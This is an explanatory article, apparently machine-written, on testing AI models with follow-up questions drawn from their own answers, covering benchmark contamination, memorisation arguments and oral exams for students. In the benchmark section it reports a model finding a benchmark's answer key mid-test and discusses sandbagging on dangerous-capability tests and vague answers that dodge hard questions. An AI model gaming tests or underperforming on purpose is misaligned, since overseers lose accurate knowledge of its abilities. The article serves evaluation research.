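# Testing AI models with questions built from their own earlier answers

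## What it means to examine a model on its own answers

To examine an AI model on its own answers, an examiner takes something the model has written, composes questions from it, and checks whether the model can explain, extend and defend the work. The models are mostly large language models, programs that learn from enormous collections of text and then produce text of their own, including computer code. Teachers do the same with students whose essays they doubt, and they have some reason to. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026) describes a course in which many students, when questioned live, could not talk through a single decision in their own work.

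Developers and researchers judge models largely by standard tests, and there are now good reasons to distrust some of the scores.

### How a benchmark score misleads

The standard test of a model is a benchmark. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a set of inputs, a set of expected outputs, and a scoring function that compares the model's outputs with the expected ones. In HumanEval, a set of programming problems that OpenAI released in 2021, each input describes a short function, and the model's code is scored by running it on prepared test cases. A list of questions like this, written in advance and given to every model, is called a fixed test set, and it makes models easy to compare. The problem is that these lists are usually on the public internet, where developers also gather their training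 text.

A score on a fixed test set measures a model's ability only if the model worked out the answers, performed as well as it could, and had not seen the questions before.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Chen and colleagues call it exact when the training data contains a test item word for word, and syntactic when the item appears with different punctuation, synonyms or phrasing. Researchers disagree about whether syntactic contamination should count, because it is hard to tell whether a model answering a reworded item is recalling or reasoning.

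A model has memorized an answer if it reproduces the answer without being able to work it out or use it. This often happens with problems that were in its training data. But a model may also be able to solve such a problem unaided, in which case its score is accurate, though only by luck.

Sandbagging, in which a candidate deliberately performs below its ability, lowers the score instead. A model would have little reason to do this on a mathematics test, but it might on a test of whether it could help with biological weapons or do AI research unaided, because a high score obliges the developer to take further precautions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 sets out thresholds for such precautions and has a section about possible sandbagging on dangerous-capability tests.

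In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how far contamination can inflate a score. They gave four base models (models without the further training that turns them into assistants) a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to produce other questions from the same test, in their original order and with the correct answers. It even reproduced the misspelling "examble" from one HumanEval problem. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the question, any options and the reference answer all matched. By that rule, 96% of HumanEval and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, had leaked into ERNIE's output. When they marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first to last among the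 four models. The other three lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points.

The lower figure reflects a penalty and does not measure ERNIE's true ability. On HumanEval alone, the adjustment lowers the model's score from 100 to 3.66, but it can probably write more working programs than that. These numbers don't show how many of the leaked problems the model would have solved without having seen them, which is what a user of the score would want to know. Developers face the same uncertainty about their own models. Anthropic reports 99.79% for Claude Opus 4.6 on a 2025 school mathematics competition and adds that contamination may have inflated the figure.

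A model can also find the answers during a test. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a benchmark of web-search questions, and found the answer key, according to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor. Anthropic has since lowered the model's best single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73%, after an improved cheating check flagged three more "unintended solutions". CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls it solution contamination when a model reaches information that improperly reveals a task's solution. CAISI points out that this can happen even when the questions are too new to have been in the model's training data. "Contamination" on its own means only that test material was in the training data.

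### The procedure

An examination on the candidate's own answers has four steps.

1. Obtain a first answer. The examiner puts an opening question, the seed question, to the candidate, or picks up something the candidate has already written.
2. Write questions from that answer.
3. Put them to the candidate.
4. Score the replies. Whoever or whatever does the scoring is the judge.

In *KIEval* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), models fill every role. The candidate answers a question from an existing benchmark. An examiner model reads the question and answer, then starts a conversation of up to five rounds about the knowledge behind them. A judge model marks each reply from 1 to 4 for accuracy, logic, relevance, coherence and conciseness, and can end the conversation early if a reply is empty or far off the subject. The final score is a weighted average in which reply *i* of *n* has weight e^(−*i*/*n*),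 so in a five-round conversation the first reply counts a little over twice as much as the last.

A small invented case makes the steps concrete. Suppose the seed question calls for a program that removes repeated names from a list, and the candidate writes this:

```
def unique_names(names):
    seen = set()
    result = []
    for name in names:
        key = name.strip().lower()
        if key in seen:
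            continue
        seen.add(key)
        result.append(name)
    return result
```

The examiner might first ask why the program keeps both `seen` and `result` instead of checking each new name against `result` alone. A good answer would be that `seen` holds the names without capitals or stray spaces, while `result` holds them as typed, so checking only `result` would let "ANA" through after "Ana". Next, the examiner might ask what the function would return for "Ana", "ANA" and "Bo" if line 9 appended `key` instead of `name`. The answer is "ana" and "bo". Finally, the examiner might ask how to change the program to keep the latest spelling of each name instead of the earliest.

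An own-output question is one that an examiner could write only after seeing the candidate's first answer. The questions about `seen` and line 9 clearly qualify, since they would be meaningless to a candidate that had solved the problem differently. The question about the latest spelling hardly qualifies, since anyone could have listed that requirement beforehand.

Real examinations also include questions that refer to an earlier answer without being own-output questions. In *LLM-as-an-Interviewer*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4o interview other models and counted how many of its 80 follow-up questions depended on the previous reply. The number was 54 when the candidate was another copy of GPT-4o and 44 when it was Qwen2.5-Math, a much weaker model. They also counted 27 dependent questions out of 80 in MT-Bench, a benchmark with two questions per conversation, but those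 27 were written before the candidate had answered anything. One of them asks the candidate to revise the second of four headlines it has just proposed, which made no sense when a candidate had produced irrelevant code instead of headlines.

### Choices that change what the test measures

Two examinations that follow the four steps can still measure rather different things, depending largely on whether the candidate can see its first answer. If the ten-line program is still visible, the candidate can answer the question about line 9 by reading it, as it could with a stranger's program. In a new session, it ordinarily sees only what the examiner copies from the earlier conversation. The examiner can paste the program back in, with or without mentioning who wrote it, or can leave it out and ask about the subject instead of a particular line. KIEval falls between these cases. In the algorithm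 as Yu and colleagues print it, the examiner model receives the first answer, but the record given to the candidate begins with the examiner's question, so the candidate sees only the parts of its answer that the question repeats.

The examiner may be a person, a program, another model or the candidate itself. A program could produce the question about line 9 by altering the line and running the result, which would also give the correct answer. A model can ask about far more, but it makes mistakes. Kim and colleagues put GPT-4o's accuracy as an interviewer at about 90%. Yu and colleagues used the earlier GPT-4 as both examiner and judge, after screening the benchmark to keep only questions GPT-4 could answer. They assumed that an advanced model can reliably assess a less advanced one, which doesn't help when the candidate is itself among the most advanced. Letting the candidate write its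 own questions avoids the need for a stronger examiner, but a candidate that has misunderstood its program may well write questions based on the same misunderstanding.

An examiner can ask the candidate to explain a choice, extend its work, or say what follows if the conditions change. Kim and colleagues use all three kinds of question. In one of their follow-ups, the candidate has to explain how it worked out Jasmine's rate of water consumption per mile. In another, based on a puzzle about David and his sisters, it has to say how many brothers David would have if each sister had two brothers. The puzzle is easy to score because it has one right answer, but a candidate could solve it without having seen the original. The question about water consumption depends more on the earlier answer and is harder to mark, because a judge has to decide whether a fluent explanation is also correct.

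The first answer can come from a test or from ordinary use. Both research groups start from benchmark questions, so every candidate gets the same opening question and the judge usually has a reference answer. But the candidate may have memorized the answer under discussion, or may have recognized the opening question as part of a test and held back from the start. These risks are lower when the first answer is a program the model wrote for a customer. In that case, the judge has no reference answer, and no two candidates will have written the same program.

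### Three methods that resemble it

The most similar method is to test a model with fresh questions, which are new or altered but do not depend on anything the model has said. Chen and colleagues describe two common ways to get them, adding material that appeared after the model's training and regenerating existing benchmarks in changed form. Qin and colleagues repeated one such comparison on 89 programming tasks, using the familiar version of each task and a version with slightly different requirements or starting code. Kimi-K3.1-Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, solved 83.8% of the familiar tasks and 68.0% of the altered ones. Qin and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model had improved at these particular tasks without a matching gain in general skill. The drop does not prove that the tasks were in the training data.

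*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) changed the surface of the questions much more drastically. It posed 80 programming problems in Python and JavaScript, where the best models in the study solved all of them, and then in five obscure languages, including Brainfuck, which has eight commands, and Shakespeare, whose programs read like play scripts. Scores in the obscure languages ranged from 0 to 11%. But the inventors of these languages made them awkward on purpose, so the gap reflects both unfamiliarity and difficulty and is weak evidence of contamination. Every test of this kind, including those built from a model's own answers, faces the problem of altering a question without making it harder.

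An adaptive test is easier to confuse with an examination on the candidate's own answers, because it also responds to those answers. *Computerized adaptive testing*, as *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to medical questions, starts with a random item from a fixed bank. After each reply, the program updates its estimate of the candidate's ability and picks the unused item that would give the most information about a candidate at that level, until it reaches a preset number of items. In the statistical model that *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses, each item has a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which is roughly how sharply the item separates stronger candidates from weaker ones. The item's information about a candidate of ability θ peaks at *a*²/4 when θ = *b*, where the candidate has an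 even chance of answering correctly. The test therefore tends to give stronger models harder items.

Adaptive selection is used mainly to shorten tests. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, includes it but cautions that the chosen items may no longer represent the whole benchmark. The program uses only whether the candidate's answer was right and ignores the reasons the candidate gave. Every item was also in the bank before the examination began, and can leak like any other.

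The third relative is the interactive examination with a fixed case. VivaBench is a good example, partly because its name suggests the opposite. A *viva voce* is an oral examination, used in thesis defences and medical schools. Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025), in *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, turned published medical cases into stored records of history, physical findings, scans and laboratory results. The model gets a short description of a patient and has to ask for the rest. An examiner program matches each request to the record and returns whatever is there. After the interview and physical examination, the model commits to a provisional diagnosis, then orders tests and gives a final one.

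This format does reveal weaknesses that a written question would miss. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the six models by this measure, put the right diagnosis first in 69% of cases when it had the full record from the outset, but in only 35% when it had to gather the findings itself. Unlike in a thesis defence, however, the candidate asks the questions, and the examiner answers them from a case fixed beforehand. The examiner never asks why the model ordered a scan or dropped a hypothesis. A model that had memorized the published case would have the diagnosis from the start.

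The main alternative is therefore to ask fresh questions. A model that has only memorised the old answers will fail these too, and they are simpler to use because an examiner can prepare them once and give the same ones to every model. Even the evidence that seems to favour interviews may instead support fresh questions. When Kim and colleagues tried their method on models they had deliberately trained on the test, they measured only the effect of altering the seed questions, without the follow-ups. A fair comparison would give both kinds of question to the same models, on the same subjects and at the same difficulty, to find out whether building questions from a model's own answers adds anything beyond making them new.

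## The argument in principle, and where a model differs from a student

The idea of examining a machine on its own work is older than language models. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a machine's typed conversation can pass for a person's. He compared this test, now called the Turing test, to a viva voce, an oral exam that shows whether someone understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, a machine has written a sonnet that opens with Shakespeare's line about a summer's day, and an interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, and the machine objects that nobody would like the comparison. Turing thought a machine that could keep answering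 like this was doing more than playing back a recording.

For a model that may have memorized a benchmark, the argument goes like this:

1. A model can store the answer to a question that was in its training data.
2. Follow-up questions depend on that answer and branch too widely for the model to have a stored reply to each.
3. Without a stored reply, a model can answer correctly only by using the ability that the seed question tests.
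4. So a model that keeps answering correctly has that ability.

The conclusion does not establish whether the model has also memorized the answer, because a candidate that memorized it but could have solved the problem anyway should pass the follow-ups too. The argument also doesn't cover a candidate that fails on purpose, which needs separate treatment.

Nobody disputes that models store answers, since ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited most of HumanEval. The claims about branching and about ability are much less secure.

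### Why stored replies run out

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass the Turing test just by looking up its replies, even if every question were built from its earlier answers. The machine stores a sensible reply to every possible remark at every point in a conversation of up to an hour, each copied from what an imaginary Aunt Bertha would have said.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, replied that such a machine could not fit in the universe. English carries about one bit of information per character, so the number of possible conversations roughly doubles with every character. Shieber put the storage capacity of the universe at no more than 10^200 bits, which is enough for conversations of about 670 characters (140 words, or less than a minute of speech). Even if the true capacity were 10^1000 times larger, the machine would run out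 of replies after about 800 words. He lowered the limit further in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) by allowing for the time that communication takes, and put it at a few seconds in a blog post, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015).

The calculation applies to a machine that is ready for any remark on any subject, but an examiner who has just read a ten-line program will ask about those ten lines. Suppose there are 20 sensible questions about the program and the examiner picks five. If each question makes sense on its own, 20 stored replies cover the examination. If each question depends on the previous reply, with 20 possibilities each time, a phone could still store all 20^5, or 3.2 million, possible conversations.

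Physics therefore doesn't prevent a model from memorizing this kind of examination. The examiner is protected because nobody has written most of these replies down, so they aren't in the training data. This protection is weaker than Shieber's, and it may not last. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers now often produce reworded training material deliberately and at scale. The protection also disappears if the examiner is predictable. Shieber describes the "cooked demo", in which a questioner keeps to a line of conversation that the machine can handle, and the transcript looks convincing to everyone who doesn't know about the arrangement.

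### Between recall and understanding

A model with no stored reply to a question may still be able to answer it from learned associations, without working anything out. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between memorization, comprehension and reasoning. It says a model that has memorized an answer reproduces it almost word for word, and usually fails if the question changes more than slightly. Comprehension, which the paper defines rather narrowly, consists of learned associations that survive rewording but involve no working out. Reasoning is a search through intermediate steps, in which both the next step and the decision to stop depend on what the search has found so far. In the paper's example, a model that has seen three school mathematics problems may have to reason through a fourth, whereas a model that has seen 10,000 can complete the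 next one by something like muscle memory. The second model could pass many follow-up questions without a stored reply to any of them.

Spiesberger and colleagues measured an effect of this sort. They trained Olmo 3, a model with public training data, on half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems set in stories, and then tested it on the other half. Its accuracy on the 125 unseen problems rose from 66.0% to 87.3%, almost as high as the 87.9% on the problems it had trained on. Its accuracy on a separate set of detective puzzles stayed at about 28%. This suggests the gain was narrow, but guessing would give about 24% on those puzzles, so they may have been too hard to show an improvement.

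The training material included worked solutions by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, so Olmo could pick up methods as well as answers. The effect was also not universal. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the same procedure raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the problems Olmo had seen but by only 2.4 points on the others. A model that has memorized a benchmark may therefore do well or badly on related questions, depending on how much they have in common with the ones it memorized.

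### What five answers can show

Suppose that a candidate that understands its work passes each follow-up question with probability 0.9, and that a candidate that has only memorized its first answer passes with probability 0.5. Five passes out of five are then (0.9/0.5)^5, or about 19, times as likely to come from the candidate that understands. Failures weigh more heavily than passes, because the candidate that understands fails only one question in ten. With two passes and three failures, the evidence favors memorization by about 39 to 1. In general, if honest candidates pass at rate *h* and memorizers at rate *m*, then *k* passes out of *n* favor understanding by

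(*h*/*m*)^*k* × ((1 − *h*)/(1 − *m*))^(*n* − *k*).

The table shows how much depends on the two rates.

| Passes out of five | *h* = 0.9, *m* = 0.5 | *h* = 0.6, *m* = 0.5 | *h* = 0.9, *m* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19 to 1 for understanding | 2.5 to 1 for understanding | 1.8 to 1 for understanding |
| 4 | 2.1 to 1 for understanding | 1.7 to 1 for understanding | 1.2 to 1 for memorization |
| 3 | 4.3 to 1 for memorization | 1.1 to 1 for understanding | 2.8 to 1 for memorization |
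| 2 | 39 to 1 for memorization | 1.4 to 1 for memorization | 6.3 to 1 for memorization |

An examiner has to combine these ratios with what she believed beforehand. If she thought the odds were 9 to 1 that the candidate had only memorized its answer, a perfect score in the first column would change her odds to about 2 to 1 in favor of understanding.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, and questions about a short text often aren't. Suppose the examiner asks about the invented program from earlier, which removes repeated names from a list. She asks why it puts each name into lower case, why it skips "ANA" after "Ana", what `seen` contains at that point, and two more similar questions. All five depend on knowing that the program ignores capitals, so a candidate will pass or fail them all together. The examiner has in effect asked one question, and a perfect score gives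 evidence of only 1.8 to 1, instead of 19 to 1.

The calculation is weakened just as much if honest models are poor at answering questions about their own work. If they pass 60% of the time, a perfect score favors understanding by only 2.5 to 1. An examiner who flags every candidate with three passes or fewer would wrongly flag 8% of honest candidates at a pass rate of 0.9, but 66% at 0.6. Asking more questions helps, though slowly. Based on the average logarithm of the ratio, an honest candidate needs about eight questions to build up evidence of 19 to 1 when the rates are 0.9 and 0.5, and about 146 when they are 0.6 and 0.5.

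Shieber reached a similar result for the Turing test. If a candidate can handle no more than half of all possible questions, the chance that it passes more than three quarters of *k* questions, picked independently and at random, is below e^(−*k*/16). For 100 questions this bound is about 1 in 500, but for five it is 0.73, which offers little reassurance. Shieber adds that the method works only if there is a gap between the pass rates of candidates with and without the ability.

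Only experiments can show whether such a gap exists for questions about a model's own answers. They have to measure how often honest models pass, and how often models that have merely memorized the first answer pass the same kind of question. It is not safe to assume an honest pass rate of 0.9, because in Kim and colleagues' interviews, overall pass rates on follow-up questions ranged from 42% to 94%, depending on the model and the subject.

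### Where the comparison with students breaks down

*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* says that an oral examination separates students who did the work from those who "can only gesture at it". This is plausible for students because someone who pays for an essay has usually skipped the reading too. Such a student lacks the knowledge behind the essay and can't acquire it in the seconds between a question and a reply.

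A model that can still see its first answer can often answer follow-up questions just by reading it, as with the question about line 9. A correct reply shows that the model can read programs, which is worth knowing, but the seed question tested whether it could write one. An examiner can check for this by giving the program and the questions to another model of similar strength. If that model does equally well, the questions are testing how well a model reads.

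The wording of a question can also give help. Challen and Zilles (2026), in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, built a chat-based examination in which one model talks to the student while a second, hidden model follows a rubric and directs the first model's questions. They split the roles to reduce the chance that the interviewer would leak answers. After reviewing the transcripts, they still found that they needed to make sure the grading credited only ideas that came from the student. A question such as "Does `seen` hold lower-case names so that 'ANA' counts as a repeat?" includes the reason it is meant to elicit, so a memorizer only has to agree.

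A student can also usually remember writing an essay, whereas a model in a new session ordinarily can't remember what it wrote before. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) showed ten models, including GPT-5, texts that the same ten models had written. When asked whether a text was their own, the models were right on average 82.1% of the time for texts of about 100 words and 72.3% for texts of about 500 words, below the 90% they would have scored by always saying no. When asked to pick the author from a list of all ten, they were right 10 to 11% of the time, about the rate of guessing. Some of the errors may come from reluctance to claim authorship. In one case GPT-5 leaned towards "no" on the grounds that it shouldn't claim a text without being certain.

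*From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), however, reviews several studies in which models did recognize their own writing, including summaries. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) reports that models' internal activations clearly separate their own summaries from human ones, although the same signal might appear for any machine-written text. Even a model that recognizes its own style has no record of why it chose one approach over another.

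The position is less clear within a single session. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted a concept in a Claude model's internal activations and asked whether it noticed anything. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without a planted concept, it never reported one. The researchers also found that some Claude models can check a text against their own earlier internal states. So when an examiner asks a model why it did something a moment ago, the reply may draw on more than the text. But an ability this unreliable is a poor basis for an examination, and the examiner can't tell whether the model is recalling its reason or has just made one up.

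Finally, a model that has memorized an answer has often learned the surrounding subject too. Well-known programming problems circulate with explanations, common mistakes and alternative solutions, and a model may have read all of them. The closest human equivalent would be a student who had memorized the library before copying the essay. In the case of Turing's examination, a model trained on the web has probably read many accounts of why the sonnet's first line scans, and it may well have read Turing's dialogue itself, so his questions would now be useless for telling recall from understanding.

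### Questions that still work

These differences rule out many of the questions an examiner would ask a student. If the model can see its earlier answer, asking it to explain a line tests only its reading. Asking why it made a choice is little better, because textbooks give the standard reasons for using a set or a loop, and a model can justify someone else's choice as fluently as its own.

Changing the conditions works better, provided that the change affects the answer and isn't itself a standard exercise. A model could easily have seen a version that keeps the latest spelling of each name instead of the earliest. A less familiar change would be to count a name as repeated only if it also appears among the previous three names. The program's `seen` set keeps every name and doesn't record their order, so the candidate has to realize that old names must now be removed and that a set alone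 can't show which is the oldest.

The examiner can also ask about consequences that aren't stated in the text. For example, she could ask for two names with the same capitalization that a reader would consider identical but the program would store as separate entries. One correct answer is "Ana Maria" typed with one space and then with two, because `strip` removes spaces only from the ends of a name. Running the program checks the answer, so no judge is needed. The candidate can still read the code, but it has to work out the effect for itself. For answers that state facts, reversing the question may help, since Nwadike and colleagues note that a model can know a relation in one direction and fail to give it in the other.

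Questions like these are good at exposing a model that can only recite, but less good at showing that a candidate could have produced the first answer itself, because a skilled reader of that answer could also pass them.

A new session without the text prevents the candidate from reading its old answer, but a candidate that has memorized the program can write it out again and read that. The examiner therefore has to change the conditions as well, and has to describe the original program in enough detail for the question to make sense. If the description is full, the candidate can take the answer from it, and if it is brief, the result is a fresh question that an examiner could have written without seeing the first answer. The examiner also risks being unfair to honest candidates, who may properly solve the problem differently the second time.

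### How a candidate shapes its own examination

An examiner who builds questions from the first answer lets the candidate decide, in part, what the examination will cover. Consider a candidate that meets the request to remove repeated names with this:

```
def unique_names(names):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(names))
```

The program removes exact repeats and keeps the remaining names in order. It has no `seen`, no line 9 and no treatment of capitals, so the examiner can't ask about them. The effect can be stronger in prose. A candidate that answers a medical question by listing several possible causes and recommending further tests has said little that an examiner could challenge, while one that commits to a diagnosis and explains why can be challenged on each reason. The more cautious candidate gets easier questions and may score higher.

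This gives models a reason to be vague, or at least means that developers could make them vague by accident. Training a model to score well in such examinations will favor first answers that are easy to defend, whether or not the model ever plans to avoid hard questions. Thin answers also make the results less informative. If they raise the memorizer's pass rate from 0.5 to 0.8, a perfect score on five questions is no stronger evidence than one pass was before.

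KIEval, the five-round interview that Yu and colleagues designed, is partly open to this problem. The judge never marks the first answer, so a thin one doesn't directly lower the candidate's score. When the answer is thin, the examiner model can use the benchmark question to ask about the subject instead. But those questions depend less on what the candidate wrote, and that dependence was supposed to make the examination hard to memorize.

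The evidence that this happens in practice is indirect. Qwen2.5-Math drew fewer dependent questions than GPT-4o, and Kim and colleagues link this to its difficulty following instructions, which led to more changes of topic. Qwen was answering badly, and nothing suggests it was being careful. The comparison shows that a poor first answer can change the questions that follow, but not that any model takes advantage of this.

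An examiner can reduce the incentive by marking the first answer as well as the replies, or by asking in the seed question for what she will need later, such as the assumptions behind a program and an input that would break it. Both make first answers more alike, although the questions built from them will still differ in difficulty. But she should be careful about penalizing brevity. If the task was only to remove exact repeats, the one-line program is the better answer, and it shouldn't lose marks because it leaves little to ask about.

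## Oral exams that ask students about their own work

Universities have long examined people on their own work, and now have a new reason to, because any student can get a model to write an essay or a program. Most of the recent evidence comes from ordinary courses, where the teacher doesn't know for certain who wrote what, so it can rarely show how often examiners are right about who did the work. It can show whether such exams are practical and how often students struggle to answer questions about work they submitted.

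### The voice exam at New York University

The students mentioned earlier, who couldn't explain decisions in their own polished reports, were taking a course on managing AI products at New York University's Stern School. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, Panos Ipeirotis and Konstantinos Rizakos write that they thought the gap between the reports and the students' explanations was too consistent to be nerves. This was a classroom observation, not a controlled test of detection. Nobody had established who wrote the reports, so we can't tell how many of these students had used a model and how many had frozen.

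The course then introduced an oral final exam run by voice agents, programs that listen and reply aloud. Students can start the exam at any time during a nine-day window. One agent checks the student's identity. A second asks about the student's project, including its goals, the choice of data, the modeling decisions and the ways it might fail. A third discusses a business case from the course. The second agent works from a description of the project and can't see the files the student submitted, so it can ask why the student chose one measure of success over another but not where a particular number on a slide came from.

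Three language models, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5, grade the transcript independently. Each gives 0 to 4 points on each of five criteria and supports every score with quotations from the transcript. Each model then reads the other two's full assessments, labelled "Peer 1" and "Peer 2", and either revises its scores or defends them. Claude then combines the assessments into a mark out of 20 and written feedback.

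| | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Students examined | 36 | 37 |
| Average length | 22 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Cost of grading, per exam | $0.29 | about $0.96 |
| Scores on which all three judges agreed, before reading one another | 29% | 49% |
| The same, afterwards | 74% | 86% |
| Students who found it more stressful than a written exam | 83% | 63% |
| Students who felt it tested their understanding | 70% | 66% |
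| Students who would prefer a written exam | 57% | 53% |
| Students who would prefer an oral exam with a person | 27% | 19% |
| Students who would prefer an oral exam with an AI | 13% | 25% |

The survey figures come from 30 students in the first class and 32 in the second. The grading costs leave out the voice service, which a $99 monthly subscription covered. At the provider's per-minute price, a 30-minute exam would cost about $3.40 in total.

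Judges who read one another's reasons can converge on a shared mistake, so the rise in agreement does not prove that their scores are accurate. Ipeirotis and Rizakos acknowledge this, although they found that the models argued from the transcript instead of settling on a middle score. The instructor and an assistant also graded all 36 exams from the first class. The instructor's marks were closest to those of Gemini, the most lenient judge, but the instructor accepted most of the stricter scores after reading the evidence behind them. Because the instructor had already read the judges' reasons, this acceptance is not an independent check, and it remains unclear whether the judges are accurate as well as consistent.

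The examiner caused more problems than the judges. In the first term, 31% of its questioning turns contained two or more questions, and over half of the students' suggestions for improvement mentioned this. A program that detects such turns and asks the model for a single question cut the figure to 11%. The third agent was also told to choose one of eight business cases at random, but in the first six days it chose the one about the property company Zillow in six of seven exams. A student could have prepared for it by asking someone who took the exam the day before. A random number now determines the case. Fewer students found the second exam stressful, but several things had changed at once and the students were different, so it isn't clear what helped.

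### Questions generated from a student's program

In programming courses, a computer can write some of the questions and work out the answers exactly. *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* (2021) proposed this method under the name "questions about learners' code". A program finds the loops, variables and functions in a student's code and inserts them into question templates. It gets the right answer by analyzing the code or running it.

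In *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs*, Lehtinen, Koutcheme and Hellas (2024) list eight question templates, and they have also put such questions to ChatGPT. For the invented program that removes repeated names, the templates could be used to ask which line is the last inside the loop that starts on line 4 (line 9), how many times the loop runs for "Ana", "ANA" and "Bo" (three times), and which values `key` takes, in order ("ana", "ana" and "bo"). These are own-output questions, and no judge has to assess the replies, but like the earlier question about line 9, they mainly test reading.

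Many students still get questions about their own work wrong. Lehtinen, Seppälä and Korhonen (2023), in *Automated Questions About Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge*, tested 291 engineering students in a second programming course. The students had just submitted a short program that averages rainfall figures, and nearly all of the programs worked. They then answered two or three multiple-choice questions about their code, such as which of several words were variable names, and 79 students (27%) got at least one wrong. The test took place in spring 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so the students could not have used it, but some may have copied code from each other or from the web.

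An examiner who treated a single wrong answer as a sign of cheating would have flagged more than a quarter of the class. If all the students had written their own programs, every flag would have been a false positive.

Judging by the published counts, most of them probably would have been. The 79 students gave 88 wrong answers between them, so at most nine got more than one wrong. If the errors had been spread at random among the class, with each question's error rate unchanged, about 80 students would have made at least one. Students who had copied programs they didn't understand would probably have made several errors each, and there is no sign of such a group in the counts. This doesn't rule out copying, because a student who understood a copied program could have answered correctly. An examiner who waited for a second wrong answer before flagging a student would have flagged no more than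 about 3% of the class.

Some errors are about vocabulary. Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen (2021), in *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*, asked beginners on an online course to answer questions in their own words about programs they had written, and about a third struggled. One student, asked for the names of a function's two parameters, answered "C and 3", which are values the function might receive. A student who confuses parameter names with values may still have written the function.

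Questions about what a program does when it runs tend to be harder. Lehtinen, Seppälä and Korhonen cite a trial with Java students in which fewer than half of the answers to such questions were right, even though the students had written the code themselves.

The nearest comparison for people who didn't write the code is *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 32 students who had completed one programming course read short programs written by Code Llama, a language model, and predicted what each program would output for three inputs. They got all three right in only 52 of 160 tasks (32.5%). More than half reported seeing Python features they didn't know. A beginner who hands in a model's program may therefore be unable to explain it.

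The difference between this 32.5% and the 73% of students who made no errors about their own rainfall programs shouldn't be credited to authorship alone. The rainfall questions were multiple-choice and deliberately simple, whereas Zi and colleagues required exact outputs and used faulty programs in half of their tasks. The Java students had to think about similar things and also did poorly, even though the code was their own. A fair comparison would involve asking people who wrote a program and people who didn't the same questions about it.

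A language model can ask more varied questions than a template. In *Explain Your Code*, Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (2026) used one to examine all 247 students on an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. The examiner, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the student's submission and asks three questions about particular lines, making the next question harder or easier depending on the reply. Students can see their code and have 16 minutes to type their answers. A separate judge marks the transcript and sees only the code the examiner quoted, so that a student with a tidy program is less likely to get marks for a poor explanation.

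On the third exercise, the only one for which the whole class was due to take the exam, exam marks had almost no relation to code quality (a rank correlation of −0.07, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The marks correlated more strongly, at 0.42, with students' average grades across their degree. So the exam measured something about the students that the quality of their code didn't. This may not have been whether they wrote the code, because students with good grades may be better at explaining any program.

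### When the examiner knows who did the work

To measure how well an oral exam detects candidates who didn't do the work, researchers have to know beforehand who did. They can then report what share of the dishonest candidates the exam catches and what share of the honest ones it wrongly flags. A limited search found no controlled study of student oral exams that gives both rates.

Some systems give a verdict on authorship anyway. *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (Church, Drake and Harris, 2025) presents a viva simulator in which Gemini 2.5 Flash reads an essay and asks the student four or five questions. The first must be about a specific, non-trivial detail. Each later question either follows up the student's reply or moves to another part of the text. The model then writes an assessment and gives a 0–100 score for its confidence that the student wrote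 the essay.

The only evidence that this works is one demonstration, in which Drake answered questions about an essay he had written as an Oxford undergraduate in 2012 and scored 95. Nobody else tried to pass as the author, so the demonstration doesn't show whether an impostor would have scored lower. The questions would also have helped an impostor. One quoted the essay's thesis and explained its central legal term before asking how the two were related. Church and colleagues present the simulator as a proof of concept and leave the final judgment to a human examiner.

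The Bar-Ilan system also assesses whether students seem to have written their code, but this doesn't affect the grade. It recorded authorship as "not established" in 19 of 461 exams. In one, the student couldn't explain a `break` statement in a loop, then asked for a different question and said they hadn't written that line. The other 18 cases may have been as clear, or the system may have been wrong about them. Without independent knowledge of who wrote the code, we can't calculate a detection rate from the total.

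Authorship is also hard to define on a course that allows students to use AI, as this one did. One student's code showed strong signs of machine generation, but the system recorded authorship as established because the student explained the code so well, even though the explanation showed only that the student understood it.

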